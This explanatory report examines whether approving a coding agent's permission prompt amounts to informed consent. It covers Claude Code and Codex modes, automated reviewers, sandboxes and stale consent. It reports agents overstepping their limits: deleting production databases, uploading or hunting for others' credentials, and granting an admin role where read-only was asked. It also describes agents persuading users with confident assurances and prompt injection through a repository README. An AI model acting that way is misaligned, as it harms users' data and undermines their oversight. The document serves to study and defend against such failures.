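# Why Approving an AI Agent's Action May Not Be Informed Consent: Scope Loss, Evidence Loss, Fatigue and Persuasion

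## How a coding agent asks for permission

A coding agent is a language-model system that reads and edits files and runs commands to carry out a programming task. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known examples. A wrong command can delete work or send private data to a stranger, so these products ask the user before taking some actions. The message they show is called an approval request, or permission prompt. Allowing the action, often with a single keypress, counts as an approval regardless of what the user understood.

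Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 agent systems in production as of April 2026 and found that 15 of them (71%) ask the user to approve individual operations while the agent works. Sixteen let users set boundaries, such as which folders the agent may touch, and 14 let users write rules. These counts don't measure how often users see or read the prompts. The paper describes runtime approval as requiring "explicit human consent" for each sensitive action, and most people would probably describe the click the same way. Whether the click is consent in any stronger sense depends partly on what the user saw before clicking, which depends on how the request works.

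### From an instruction to a held command

Suppose a developer has copied a project from a public code repository and types into Claude Code, "Get this project running on my machine." Claude Code, the host program on the developer's computer, sends that sentence to the language model with a list of tools, such as one that reads a file and one that runs a shell command. The model has no direct access to the computer and can act on it only by returning a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a tool and its arguments. The host program then either performs the operation or blocks it.

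The first tool call will probably be to read the project's README, the file where developers leave instructions. The host program reads the file and adds its text to the conversation. The README has an instruction for newcomers to run a script named `setup.sh`, so the model returns a second call, for the shell command `./setup.sh`. This cycle of calls and results is the agent loop, and it runs until the model answers without calling a tool.

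Before the second call reaches the computer, the host program checks it against the user's rules. Anthropic emphasises that Claude Code, not the model, enforces these rules, so an instruction typed into the chat may change what the model attempts but not the rules. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules. It applies the first match, even if a narrower rule later in that order also matches. If no rule matches, the need for approval depends on the kind of operation. Reading a file in the project needs no approval, and neither does a fixed set of read-only commands such as `ls`, which lists a folder's contents. A setup script is outside that set, so in Manual mode, the setting for users who want to review actions themselves, the host program stops and displays a prompt.

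Anthropic's documentation shows a permission prompt for `npm test`, a command that runs a project's tests. The prompt has a title ("Bash command", after the program that interprets shell commands), a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself, a line stating that the command requires approval, and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The prompt for the setup script would presumably follow the same layout. The developer would see a description supplied by the model, such as "Run the project's setup script", and the ten-character command, but none of the script's contents.

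If the developer agrees, the script runs as an ordinary process under the developer's account. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes agents of this kind as acting "with their owner's authority". The script can open any file the developer can open, including saved access keys, and can contact outside servers. Rules about files offer less protection than a user might expect. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* (May 2026 version) warns that a rule against reading a file covers the agent's own file tools and a few recognised commands, but not a script that opens the file itself. A rule against reading `.env`, a file where projects often keep passwords, would not have stopped `setup.sh` from reading it.

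A sandbox can close that gap. It is a restriction that the operating system places on a running process. For example, it may let the process write only inside the project folder and block it from using the network. The restriction applies regardless of how the command is worded, and it limits what an action can reach after the permission rules have allowed it to start.

Codex runs in a sandbox by default, whereas Claude Code users have to turn one on, and this changes what the developer is asked to approve. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as of June 2026, Codex in its standard preset reads files, makes edits and runs commands inside the project folder without asking, with the network switched off. It requests approval to edit files elsewhere or to run a command that needs the network. A setup script that only creates a few configuration files would run without a prompt,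 but one that downloads software libraries would trigger a request. The developer would then be deciding whether to allow an action outside the sandbox more than judging the script itself.

The README in this example came from a stranger, which exposes the agent to prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in content the agent reads, such as a file, a web page or a tool's output, to make it serve the attacker instead of the user. The attack works because agents "unavoidably conflate instructions and data" (Michael and Roesner, 2026, *How Agents Ask for Permission*). The model receives both the developer's request and the README's text as language it might act on. Harmful tool calls can also happen without an attacker, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists three other causes. The model may be overeager and go past what the user would allow, or it may make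 an honest mistake about what a command will affect. It may also pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic reports that it does not currently see this in practice.

### The answers a prompt offers

In the documentation of November 2026, the `npm test` prompt has four options. The user can allow only the call on the screen, allow it and not be asked again about `npm test *`, allow it and hand later reviews to an automated reviewer (auto mode), or refuse.

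Choosing "don't ask again" creates an allow rule, a stored setting that lets a class of tool calls run without asking. A rule for `npm test *` covers `npm test` with any arguments, because the asterisk stands for any text. Claude Code saves the rule in a settings file, normally at the root of the project repository, and applies it in every later session there. For file edits, the broader approval lasts only until the session ends.

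The third yes changes who reviews calls from then on. Of the four answers, one refuses the call, one permits only that call, and two also apply to calls the model has not yet proposed.

Anthropic limits how much a saved rule can allow. Claude Code offers the broader answers only when the prompt can display everything they would allow. If the user approves a chain of commands, it saves a separate rule for each part that needs one, up to five, rather than one rule for the whole chain. Wang and colleagues object that "always allow" answers across the industry only widen what an agent may do, and that products have no principled way of narrowing it again. The objection fits Claude Code fairly well, because a saved rule for a shell command stays in force until the user finds it in the `/permissions` dialog and deletes it.

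Answering no without a comment stops the agent's turn, but if the user presses Tab and types a reason, the model receives it and continues working. The user can also add a comment to a yes, but Claude Code runs the command before passing the comment to the model. "Yes, but leave the database alone" would therefore arrive too late to affect that command. A developer who wants to attach a condition to the setup script has to refuse it and explain why.

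### Permission modes

How often a user sees these prompts depends on the permission mode, a setting that determines which actions run without asking. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes six modes for Claude Code. Codex gets similar results by combining a sandbox setting with an approval policy. The table is based on Anthropic's documentation from autumn 2026 and OpenAI's from June 2026, and its pairings of the two products' settings are approximate.

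| Mode | What Claude Code runs without asking the user | What happens to `./setup.sh` in Claude Code | Nearest setting in Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask each time (Manual) | Reads only | The user gets a prompt | Read-only sandbox; edits, commands and network use need approval |
| Accept edits | Reads, file edits and common file commands in the working folder | The user gets a prompt | Edits run in the workspace; commands outside a trusted set need approval |
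| Plan | Reads, and exploratory commands that an automated reviewer clears | The automated reviewer checks it; the user does if that reviewer is unavailable | Read-only sandbox |
| Automated review (auto) | Whatever the automated reviewer clears | The automated reviewer checks it | Auto-review, inside the usual sandbox |
| Bypass | Nearly everything | It runs at once | Full access, with no sandbox and no approvals |

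In accept edits mode, the agent can edit files and run common file commands without asking. These commands include `rm`, which deletes files, as long as the target is inside the working folder. The mode is meant for developers who will review the changes afterwards, in an editor or a list of differences.

In plan mode, the agent explores the project and writes a proposal, and it normally makes no edits until the user accepts the plan. With the same keypress, the user accepts the plan and chooses either automated review or a prompt for each edit. A user who reads the plan carefully and chooses automated review has approved a description of the work and left the review of individual actions to a machine.

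Bypass mode, which is started with the flag `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, removes almost all prompts. On first use, Claude Code displays a warning and asks the user to accept responsibility for whatever follows. Anthropic recommends the mode only for isolated environments such as containers, where the agent cannot damage the host machine. The sixth mode, `dontAsk`, suits unattended jobs because it refuses every call that would otherwise produce a prompt.

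Other products handle permission differently. Michael and Roesner examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action that had a permissions policy. They found no way to switch this off or to approve anything in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, gave them no way to set permissions for that browser.

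*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing whose default resembles the accept edits mode. Its agents work freely in the user's workflow and data folders, but they must ask before submitting a workflow or writing anywhere else in the home directory. The home directory restriction keeps an agent from loosening its own permissions by rewriting its configuration file without asking.

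### Automated review becomes the default

When Anthropic first offered auto mode, as a research preview, Claude Code still defaulted to a mode in which "every file write and bash command asks for approval" (*Auto mode for Claude Code*). Months later, on 7 August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. It cited a trial in which the automated reviewer caught far more dangerous commands than paid testers did. An update of 22 October extended the default to new sessions in most Claude apps on those plans, starting the following week. By late November, Anthropic listed auto as the built-in starting mode on every plan for interactive Claude Code sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor, for users with a recent version. Users and administrators can still choose Manual.

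In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, decides whether to permit actions in place of the user. Claude Code first sets aside any allow rules so broad that they would let almost any code run, then applies the user's remaining rules. It allows edits inside the working folder and most reads, and sends nearly everything else to the classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds tool results because they could contain injected instructions, and withholds the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action. The classifier would therefore seem to judge `./setup.sh` by the command and the developer's request, without seeing the script's contents if the script came with the repository and the agent had only read it.

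Delegation makes the check harder. The main agent can start another agent, called a subagent, to do part of a task, such as installing the project's libraries while the main agent edits code. In the subagent's input, the main agent's instructions look the same as a user's request, so every task appears to have the user's authority. The classifier therefore reviews the task before the subagent starts, each action as it comes up, and the finished work before the main agent receives the report.

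OpenAI had made a more limited change by June 2026. Codex sent approval requests to the user by default, but the user could route them to a separate reviewer agent instead. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the sandbox and its limits stay the same, and the reviewer rules only on requests to go beyond those limits. OpenAI says it keeps the two agents separate because an agent built to finish the task is under pressure to treat an approval as one more obstacle.

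As of April 2026, according to Wang and colleagues, no deployed system relied on a language model alone to determine whether an action was safe. That is no longer true of most shell commands in a default Claude Code session, where a classifier model decides unless a rule already has. Claude Code still prompts the user when an ask rule applies or when the agent first tries to read a file outside the working folder. It also goes back to asking the user after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. If Claude Code recognises that a command would delete the home directory or another critical folder, it shows a prompt in the terminal and refuses the command if nobody answers within two minutes.

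## What informed consent requires and what a click records

A developer who has read `setup.sh` line by line and one who approves it out of habit press the same key, and Claude Code runs the script either way. Medicine has long had a similar gap between a patient's signature on a form and their actual agreement, and most of the theory of informed consent developed around it.

### Autonomous authorisation and effective consent

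Medical ethicists usually divide informed consent into five elements: disclosure, understanding, voluntariness, competence and the act of consenting. Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, accept this list as a summary of what hospitals and courts look for, but not as a definition. They point out that a physician undergoing a procedure can give well-informed consent without anyone disclosing anything to her. Similarly, a developer who wrote `setup.sh` knows what she is approving, even though the prompt shows only the script's name.

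Faden and Beauchamp argue that "informed consent" has two meanings. One is autonomous authorisation, which a person gives by intentionally authorising someone to act, with substantial understanding and substantially free of control by others. She uses her own right or power over the matter to give another person the right to proceed, accepts some responsibility for the result, and understands that she is doing both. A patient who merely submits to the doctor's orders has assented without authorising anything.

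The other meaning is effective consent, which is whatever satisfies an institution's rules. A person can give either kind of consent without the other. Faden and Beauchamp describe a nineteen-year-old who, after detailed discussions with the transplant team, agrees to give her twin sister a kidney in a state where the age of consent to surgery is twenty-one. She has autonomously authorised the operation, but her consent has no legal effect. Conversely, a North Carolina statute treated a signed form as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood it, even if the patient had not.

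An approval in a coding agent is effective consent because the product sets the rule and pressing yes satisfies it. Faden and Beauchamp think autonomous authorisation should be the moral standard for judging such rules, though they don't require any fixed share of consents to meet it. Other things being equal, they consider one set of rules better than another if it produces more autonomous authorisations, wrongly rejects fewer of them, and accepts fewer consents that fall short. A permission prompt rarely rejects a genuine authorisation, but it is weak on the last criterion because it accepts a yes from someone who hasn't read the prompt.

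The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets a more demanding rule. It defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, given through a statement or a clear affirmative action. Pressing yes is an affirmative action, but whether the consent is specific and informed would depend on what the prompt displayed. The GDPR is only a comparison here, because its definition governs the processing of personal data, not commands that an agent runs on a computer. If a command did process personal data on the basis of consent, that consent would have to come from the people the data describe, who may not include the developer approving the command.

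The medical theory doesn't transfer perfectly either. Faden and Beauchamp confine the term "informed consent" to medicine and research, though they grant that the concept could be extended to any substantially autonomous authorisation, such as authorising an appliance repair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* reviews seven reasons for requiring consent. Some of them, such as ownership of one's own body, have little bearing on a shell command, but protecting people from harm and leaving them in charge of their own affairs both apply to a developer's files.

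### Consent to an action under a description

O'Neill (2001) argues in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* that consent, like belief, is always directed at some description of an action. A householder can believe that the man at the door is a courier without believing that he is a burglar, even if the courier is a burglar. Likewise, someone who consents to an action under one description does not automatically consent to the action's consequences, its more specific aspects, or even what the description logically implies. In one of O'Neill's examples, a patient agrees to a genetic test without understanding what a positive result would mean, and so has not agreed to receive the bad news.

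"Run the project's setup script" and "send the saved access keys to a stranger's server" could describe the same event. A developer who approves the event under the first description has not approved it under the second, even though the first is true. O'Neill's point therefore applies even when the prompt is accurate.

O'Neill concludes that people consent to rather little, so consent can justify rather little. Taken strictly, this would undermine almost every approval, because any command has effects that nobody thinks about, such as adding a line to a log. But some omissions matter more than others, and Dougherty (2020), in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, offers a way to distinguish them. In one of his cases, a physician doesn't tell a patient that removing his prostate will make him sterile. The patient, who does not want to become sterile, signs the form. The physician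 had a duty to tell him, and the patient signed because the physician breached that duty, so the signature can't justify the operation. If the missing fact had been irrelevant to the patient's decision, the physician would still have been negligent, but the omission would not have invalidated the consent. By this standard, a prompt can leave out the log entry but not the upload of the keys.

### From the conditions to the click

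The case against treating a click as consent can now be set out as an argument:

1. An approval makes an action the user's own only if it is informed consent.
2. Informed consent requires a competent person who understands what matters about the action and who authorises it intentionally and voluntarily.
3. The click does not establish any of these conditions.
4. Therefore, the click alone does not make the action the user's own.

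An action is "the user's own" here if the agent carries it out on the user's authority and the user shares responsibility for it. Many approvals probably are informed consent, because the user knew what the command would do and wanted it done, but the keypress alone is not enough to show this.

### Approval as a brake or an assignment of blame

A product designer could reasonably defend approval prompts as a way to hold an action long enough for a person to stop it, even if nobody meant the approval to be consent. But that defence doesn't make the click a source of authority, because a person who could have stopped an action and didn't has not thereby authorised it.

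The defence also depends on how well approval prompts stop unsafe actions. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny actions that an agent proposed, half of which broke the restrictions in the agent's instructions. The 20 volunteers who saw a conventional prompt with a short description approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests (55%) and 110 of 120 legitimate ones. Real users see far fewer unsafe requests than these volunteers did, and may be less alert to them.

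Another reply is that whoever approves an action is responsible for the result, informed or not, much as the law often holds people to contracts they signed without reading. A company may have good practical reasons for such a rule. But a rule about who pays for damage needs its own justification, and it can easily make the wrong person pay.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the nearest human operator takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. Blaming the operator protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators relied on a reading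 from another tank, which stayed full, and shut off pumps that would have cooled the core. News reports blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes but argues that the focus on them drew attention away from the people who designed the control room and from managers who had put off repairs.

The developer who approves `./setup.sh` is also the nearest human, and may be relying on an indicator that someone else designed. But the developer has more control than the operators did, because refusing is easy and the script is there to read. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, a report on a workshop of thirty experts, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) list what a person needs for effective oversight: the power to intervene, enough access to understand the situation, the authority to act, and procedures for escalating a problem. A developer working alone usually has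 the power and the authority, but the prompt may not provide enough information to understand the situation. Blaming the developer therefore seems fair if a quick look at the script would have revealed the problem, but much less fair if finding it would have taken an hour of tracing through downloaded libraries.

An approval can let the user stop an agent's action, or determine who is liable for it, without being consent. Neither function makes the action one the user authorised, so consent is still required.

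### Partial knowledge, waiver and delegation

People often give valid consent while knowing only part of what they are agreeing to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that no patient could be informed of every fact, and it describes three legal standards for deciding which facts to disclose: what professionals customarily mention, what a reasonable patient would find relevant, and what the particular patient would find relevant. Some philosophers think a person needs to understand even less, only a basic description such as "an injection", provided the other side has taken reasonable steps to explain the purpose and the risks. On this view, a developer who knows that a script is about to run on her machine would understand enough.

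But the lenient view puts more weight on what the person asking for consent has done, and a prompt that displays ten characters and a one-line description discloses very little about risk. Two other accounts also focus on the asker. *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (2011) challenges the idea that valid consent in clinical research must be an autonomous authorisation, and proposes a fair transaction instead. O'Neill (2003), in *Some limits of informed consent*, values consent mainly as an assurance that nobody has deceived or coerced the patient. Someone who prefers these accounts would examine the product's conduct more than the user's state of mind, but a keypress is no better as a record of that conduct.

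How much understanding consent requires also depends on the stakes. In the encyclopedia's example, a busy nurse about to draw blood does not owe an uninformed patient a long explanation of the remote risks of a clean needle. Surgery requires more explanation. Many approval requests are closer to the blood test, and a developer who approves `npm test` in her own project without considering every test has probably consented as fully as she needs to. The argument is strongest when the blast radius, meaning everything an action can change or expose if it goes wrong, is large.

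A user might also waive the information, but an unread click is poor evidence that she has. Many ethicists accept that a patient may ask a doctor to spare her the details, because informed consent is her right and not her duty. A developer who presses yes without reading may be doing the same, but only if she knows roughly what she is giving up and chooses to give it up. Before the user study in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of the 16 participants reported choosing "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts, which is not the same as deciding to trust what they were allowing. O'Neill makes a similar point about patients who don't object, some of whom are too weary to do so or wrongly believe that they have no other option.

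The objection from delegation is harder to answer. Faden and Beauchamp allow that a patient could autonomously authorise a physician to make every decision about her treatment. More generally, they allow that a person can authorise someone broadly, within general guidelines, or only for one carefully defined procedure. A developer who types "Get this project running, and do whatever setup it needs" may already have authorised the agent to install libraries and run the setup script, even if she understands none of the later prompts.

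This is a good reason to think that users authorise more than a prompt-by-prompt count would include, but in the example the authority comes from the instruction, and the click at most confirms it. Someone who asks for a working project has not asked the agent to send her access keys to a stranger. If the script does this, neither her instruction nor her uninformed click authorises it.

According to the encyclopedia, bioethicists usually frown on blanket consent, but find it easier to accept if the patient can resume control at any time. A user who delegates broadly to an agent may resume control too late. In an example from Jenkins and colleagues, an agent booking a restaurant gives the user's address to one provider, the booking fails, and the agent tries another. The user can stop the agent at that point, but the first provider still has the address.

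A product should not infer from a long run of approvals that the user has delegated the decision. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners make permission decisions, argues that repeatedly clicking "allow" is not by itself evidence that users want the system to decide the same way for them in future. They may be tired or under pressure to deliver. Users can also consent to a policy, such as an allow rule, but they have to consent to the policy itself.

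### What the keypress is evidence of

A click is some evidence that the conditions for informed consent are met. A developer who presses yes when she could have pressed no has probably done so on purpose, and ordinarily nobody has threatened her. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (Singh, 2022) lists nine criteria for consent, and a click clearly satisfies one of them, that consent be an observable communication. Other criteria are that the person's beliefs are true and complete, that she is paying attention, and that the other party has not misled her. A click cannot establish any of these, because a careful user and a careless one can produce the same click.

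A click doesn't show whether the user is competent to make the decision, either. Faden and Beauchamp treat competence as the ability to perform a particular task, which people can have in different degrees. A user may be able to judge a request to delete a file but not a change to a cloud server's access rules. Claude Code accepts an approval without testing whether the user can judge the action.

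Farzulla (2026), in *The Axiom of Consent*, goes further and holds that permissions and vetoes show who controls a decision but are not, by themselves, evidence of consent. That is right about merely having a veto, but pressing yes on a particular request is a separate act and is at least weak evidence of consent. A more defensible version of the premise is that one cannot tell from a click alone whether an approval meets the conditions for informed consent. This is enough for the argument and allows for other evidence. If the user opened the script first, or refused an earlier version of the command and explained why, there is much better reason to call the approval informed.

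### Four questions about one approval

Dougherty's reasoning suggests testing an approval that may have gone wrong by asking whether the user would have decided differently if one thing about the situation had been corrected. The test uses four corrections, each corresponding to a way approvals fall short of consent.

| Failure | Condition mainly in doubt | Would the user have decided otherwise... |
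|---|---|---|
| Scope loss: the action has effects outside those the user believed they were allowing | Understanding what the action is | if shown its true effects? |
| Evidence loss: facts needed to judge whether the action is justified are missing or too scattered to use | Understanding its purpose, risks and alternatives | if shown the reasons and history? |
| Approval fatigue: scrutiny declines as requests accumulate | Understanding and, in a reflexive click, intention | if meeting the prompt fresh? |
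| Persuasion: the agent's wording or confidence wins approval without helping the user judge the request | Voluntariness, and sometimes understanding | if the agent's argument were removed? |

An argument that helps the user judge the request does not undermine consent. Jenkins and colleagues use "persuasion" for an open appeal to someone's conscious deliberation and "manipulation" for covertly undermining it. The persuasion entry in the table matches neither definition, because it covers manipulation and also cases where an honest agent is confidently wrong and the user accepts its assurance instead of checking.

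Suppose a developer called Marta asks an agent to fix two failing tests in an online shop's software. Late in the afternoon, after forty other permission prompts, the agent asks to run `./reset.sh staging-2`, with the description "Reset the test database". Above the prompt, it has written that it confirmed the reset is safe and that nothing else will fix the tests. Marta presses yes. The script wipes the database on `staging-2`, a server she shares with her team, and deletes a folder of product photos that has no backup. An hour earlier, the agent had read a colleague's note in the project asking everyone to leave that database alone until Thursday.

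Marta would have refused if the prompt had mentioned the photos, so her approval involved scope loss. It also involved evidence loss, because she would have waited until Thursday if the prompt had included the colleague's note, even with no mention of the photos. If the same prompt had been her first of the day, she would have noticed the name `staging-2` and realised that this was the shared server, so approval fatigue was involved too. Without the agent's assurance, she would have opened the script before answering, which points to persuasion even though she would not have refused outright.

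Another developer might have wiped the server no matter what the prompt contained or how rested he was. For him, the answer to all four questions is no. The prompt was still bad, but its defects don't explain his choice, so he can't use them to disown it.

Testing one correction at a time can also miss a failure. Marta might be too tired by the forty-first prompt to read a list of effects, and the prompt might not contain one. Adding the list alone wouldn't change her decision because she wouldn't read it, and rest alone wouldn't change it because she would have no list to read. She would refuse only if she were rested and the prompt contained the list. Anyone investigating a bad approval should therefore test combinations of corrections as well as single ones.

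Nobody can test what Marta would have done with a different prompt, but an experiment can compare groups of people who see different prompts. Hossain and colleagues showed a second group of 20 volunteers the exact arguments of each call, and this group approved 52 of 120 unsafe requests (43.3%). A third group, which also saw the user's original instructions and a log of what the agent had done, approved 39 of 120 (32.5%). Because both groups saw the arguments, the difference of about 11 percentage points is a better estimate of what the instructions and log contribute than the full drop from 55% with the conventional prompt. Approvals of legitimate requests fell only from 90.0% to 87.5%, so the volunteers weren't simply refusing everything more often. The groups were small and the researchers call their analysis exploratory, so the estimate is rough. It is also an average, so it can't show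 which particular approvals would have changed.

This report groups the evidence under four failures, but researchers divide the subject differently. *Options, Not Clicks* refers to "consent fatigue". *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) uses "uninformative approval" for prompts that show a command but not its effects on the user's files, which could involve scope loss, evidence loss or both. Hossain and colleagues describe a "cumulative" authorization failure, in which a step that looks harmless completes something the user has forbidden. In their example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. This is both scope loss, because the user would release data they did not mean to, and evidence loss, because only the history shows what the file contains.

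## Scope loss: approving more than the prompt shows

Marta believed she was allowing a script to reset a test database, but the script also deleted a folder of product photos. Let B be the set of effects the user believes they are allowing, and C the set of effects that occur. Scope loss happens when C is not contained in B (C ⊄ B). The user did not knowingly allow the effects in C but outside B (C \ B), which in Marta's case include the loss of the photos.

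B includes more than the user could list. A developer who lets a command delete everything in the build folder may not know any of the file names, but B includes every deletion because each one fits her description. B also includes outcomes she accepts as possible without expecting them. If she approves a database upgrade knowing that it sometimes fails halfway, a half-finished upgrade isn't scope loss. There is also no scope loss when a script does less than she expected, because C is still inside B.

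The definition doesn't depend on harm, so an extra effect counts even if it is harmless, and a disaster that the user understood and allowed does not. It doesn't depend on the prompt either, because what the prompt displays is a separate set, which may be larger or smaller than B. A user may know from experience that `npm test` also writes a report to disk, even though the prompt omits it, or she may overlook a line that the prompt includes.

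### Commands that hide their effects

A command can name a program without revealing what it does, as with `./setup.sh`. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, which analyses 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, gives the example of a prompt for `python3 setup.py`. This command runs the Python code in the file `setup.py`. Python programmers have long used a file of that name to install packages, so a developer who sees the command will probably believe she is allowing an installation. But the file can contain whatever code its writer chose.

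Opening the file first helps, but it may not be enough. The same study describes an agent that runs `cargo build`, which compiles a project written in Rust, on a project that uses a malicious outside library. A build script in that library reads the user's SSH key, which gives access to remote servers, and changes the user's command-line settings. A developer could read every file of her own project and still miss this. Even if she read the script too, it could download more code when it runs.

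Prompts that show the whole operation can be just as hard to interpret. The study reproduces one from Codex. The user had asked the agent to replace the word "hello" in a file one folder up, and the agent proposed a chain of commands to check whether the file existed, make the replacement and search for the result. A reader needs to know shell syntax to see that only the middle part changes anything. In another report, an agent tried to delete a file named with a single tilde (~). The shell interprets an unquoted tilde as the user's home directory, so the command deleted that directory instead.

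The researchers list uninformative prompts as one cause in 31 of the 290 reports. People mostly write such reports after something has gone wrong, so the count is weak evidence of how often an ordinary approval covers more than the prompt shows.

An experienced developer can suffer scope loss even if she knows a script can do anything, because knowing that something could happen is different from allowing it. Someone who hands her car to a parking attendant knows he could drive it to another city, but she hasn't given him permission to do so. Similarly, the developer's knowledge doesn't put everything the script could do into her B. She approved the script because she assumed it did what its name suggests, and if anyone had asked her to let it upload her keys, she would have refused.

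If the operating system runs a script in a sandbox that confines it to the project folder and cuts off the network, a developer can correctly believe that the script might do anything to that folder but nothing else. She can then approve it without reading it, provided she is willing to lose the folder. But the sandbox does not protect what is inside it. A sandboxed agent can still delete any project file it can write to and leak credentials that the sandbox shares with it.

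### Reach through credentials

A credential, such as an access token, is a string of characters that a remote service accepts as proof that the caller may act. The service checks whether the token is valid and what it permits, but usually has no record of why someone issued it. A token that a developer created to let a script read test data may also permit deletions in the live database. A single request can then destroy a company's data, as happened at PocketOS in 2026, when a coding agent deleted the production database and backups. In such cases C depends on a setting stored at the service, which the command in the prompt doesn't show.

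Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents in which its agents went too far. In one, an agent tried to run migrations, which change a database's structure, on a production database. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. In a third example, adapted from the log, an agent runs into a login error partway through a task and starts searching configuration files for other tokens. Anthropic designed auto mode to block this search because the tokens could belong to a different task.

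A person reviewing each action in Manual mode might never get the chance to stop that search. The usual command for searching text is `grep`, which Anthropic's documentation lists among the read-only commands that normally run without a prompt. The search changes nothing on the computer, but it gives the agent access that it can use in its next call. The user might then see a prompt for that call, with no indication that the agent took the token from another job.

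An agent can also create a credential that grants more access than the task needs. Anthropic reports that Claude, asked to set up read-only access to billing data, chose a cloud role with full administrative control over the account. Auto mode caught the mismatch. A user reviewing the request by hand would have needed to know what the role grants, and the role's name may not make that clear.

Lecture slides from UT Austin describe a related gap, using a program that sends grades to Canvas, a system that universities use to run courses. The agent's host program can pause the command that starts this program. Once the program is running, its requests to Canvas are not tool calls, so no permission rule applies to them, and the operating system can't check whether a grade is right. The slides also give the example of a vague instruction, "fix grades and notify everyone", combined with production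 credentials. Which grades change, to what values, and who receives a message become clear only during execution. A user who approves the task at the start can't have an accurate B in any detail, because C isn't settled yet.

An agent may also need permission to access an account by one route but not by another. Michael and Roesner found that ChatGPT's agent mode opened Gmail in its remote browser without asking, although it needed permission to access Gmail outside that browser. Someone used to seeing those prompts could reasonably believe that no agent would access her mail without one.

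### Stale consent

Scope loss can occur even when a user understands a command perfectly, if the system changes before the command runs or a name in the command comes to refer to something else. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call*, a paper on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML, calls this stale consent. It argues that approval interfaces wrongly tie consent to things such as a tool, a set of arguments or a permission scope, which can stay the same while the effect changes.

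The paper lists five causes, which are easy to illustrate with everyday operations:

- **Alias expansion.** An email to the address `team` goes to whoever is on the list when the mail server looks it up.
- **Query re-evaluation.** A database query selects its records afresh each time it runs.
- **Default arguments.** If a refund request leaves out the amount, the system fills one in, and it may choose the full price.
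- **Mutable pointers.** A label such as "latest version" refers to one file today and another tomorrow, because someone can move it.
- **State drift.** Other people and programs keep changing the data that the action depends on.

In an invented example, an agent tidying a company's customer database asks to run `DELETE FROM accounts WHERE status = 'inactive'`. The user checks and finds three inactive accounts, numbered 101, 102 and 103, so B is the deletion of those three. After she checks but before she approves the request, a colleague's program marks two seasonal customers, 240 and 241, as inactive. The command runs exactly as she read it and deletes five accounts. C \ B is the deletion of 240 and 241. Checking that the command's text had not changed would not have caught the problem.

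The paper proposes EffectGuard, a program that sits between the agent and its tools and works with any model. It first does a dry run to work out what the action would change, without changing anything. In the example, the dry run would list three accounts, and the user would approve that list instead of the query. Just before the action runs, EffectGuard works out the effects again and checks that the user approved every one. It would now find five deletions, two of which were not on the list, so the earlier approval would not cover the action.

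To test this, the researchers had language models propose tool calls in four controlled domains with data that could change, using four designs of API (the interface through which a program calls a service). Approving the tool, the session or the arguments let through unsafe, broadened effects in 7.8% of the 1,377 valid proposals, while EffectGuard let through none. The domains were set up to study stale consent, so 7.8% is not an estimate of how often it happens in everyday use. API designs in which a call identifies its target indirectly produced substantially more opportunities for stale consent than designs in which the call names a concrete target.

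The paper also tested two simpler remedies. Resolved-argument approval replaces names and queries with the values they stand for before asking the user to approve. Snapshot locking blocks the action if the relevant data has changed since approval. The table applies each method to the invented example, assuming that the snapshot and the recheck cover the choice of server as well as the accounts.

| Change before execution | Approve the query's text | Approve the three account numbers | Lock to a snapshot | Recheck the effects |
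|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 and 241 become inactive | Deletes five accounts | Deletes the three listed | Stops | Stops |
| 103 becomes active again | Deletes 101 and 102 | Deletes all three | Stops | Deletes 101 and 102 |
| The database's name now points to another server | Deletes every inactive account there | Deletes any accounts there with those numbers | Stops | Stops |

In the experiment, snapshot locking prevented every unsafe effect, but it also blocked harmless actions whose effects had not broadened, none of which EffectGuard blocked. Resolved-argument approval worked well where the researchers could apply it, but they could do so in only 49.0% of cases. It still let unsafe effects through when a pointer moved or the system supplied a default.

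The second row also shows a limit of defining scope loss by containment. The user agreed to delete account 103 because it was inactive. If she approved the deletion by account number and the customer then started using the account again, the deletion would still match her approval, and C would still be inside B. But her reason for approving it would no longer hold, and checking whether the effects had grown would not detect that.

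Other researchers propose tests that would. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes a check at the point when the effect of an agent's action becomes permanent. The evidence that gave the agent authority to act, such as an earlier approval or a record of how a web page looked, must still be fresh and eligible, must have come before the action, and must concern the same effect. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which checks agents' tool calls against a policy, ties each confirmation to the exact proposal and to a particular revision of the data that the authorisation depends on. If account 103 became active again, that revision would be out of date and the user would have to confirm again.

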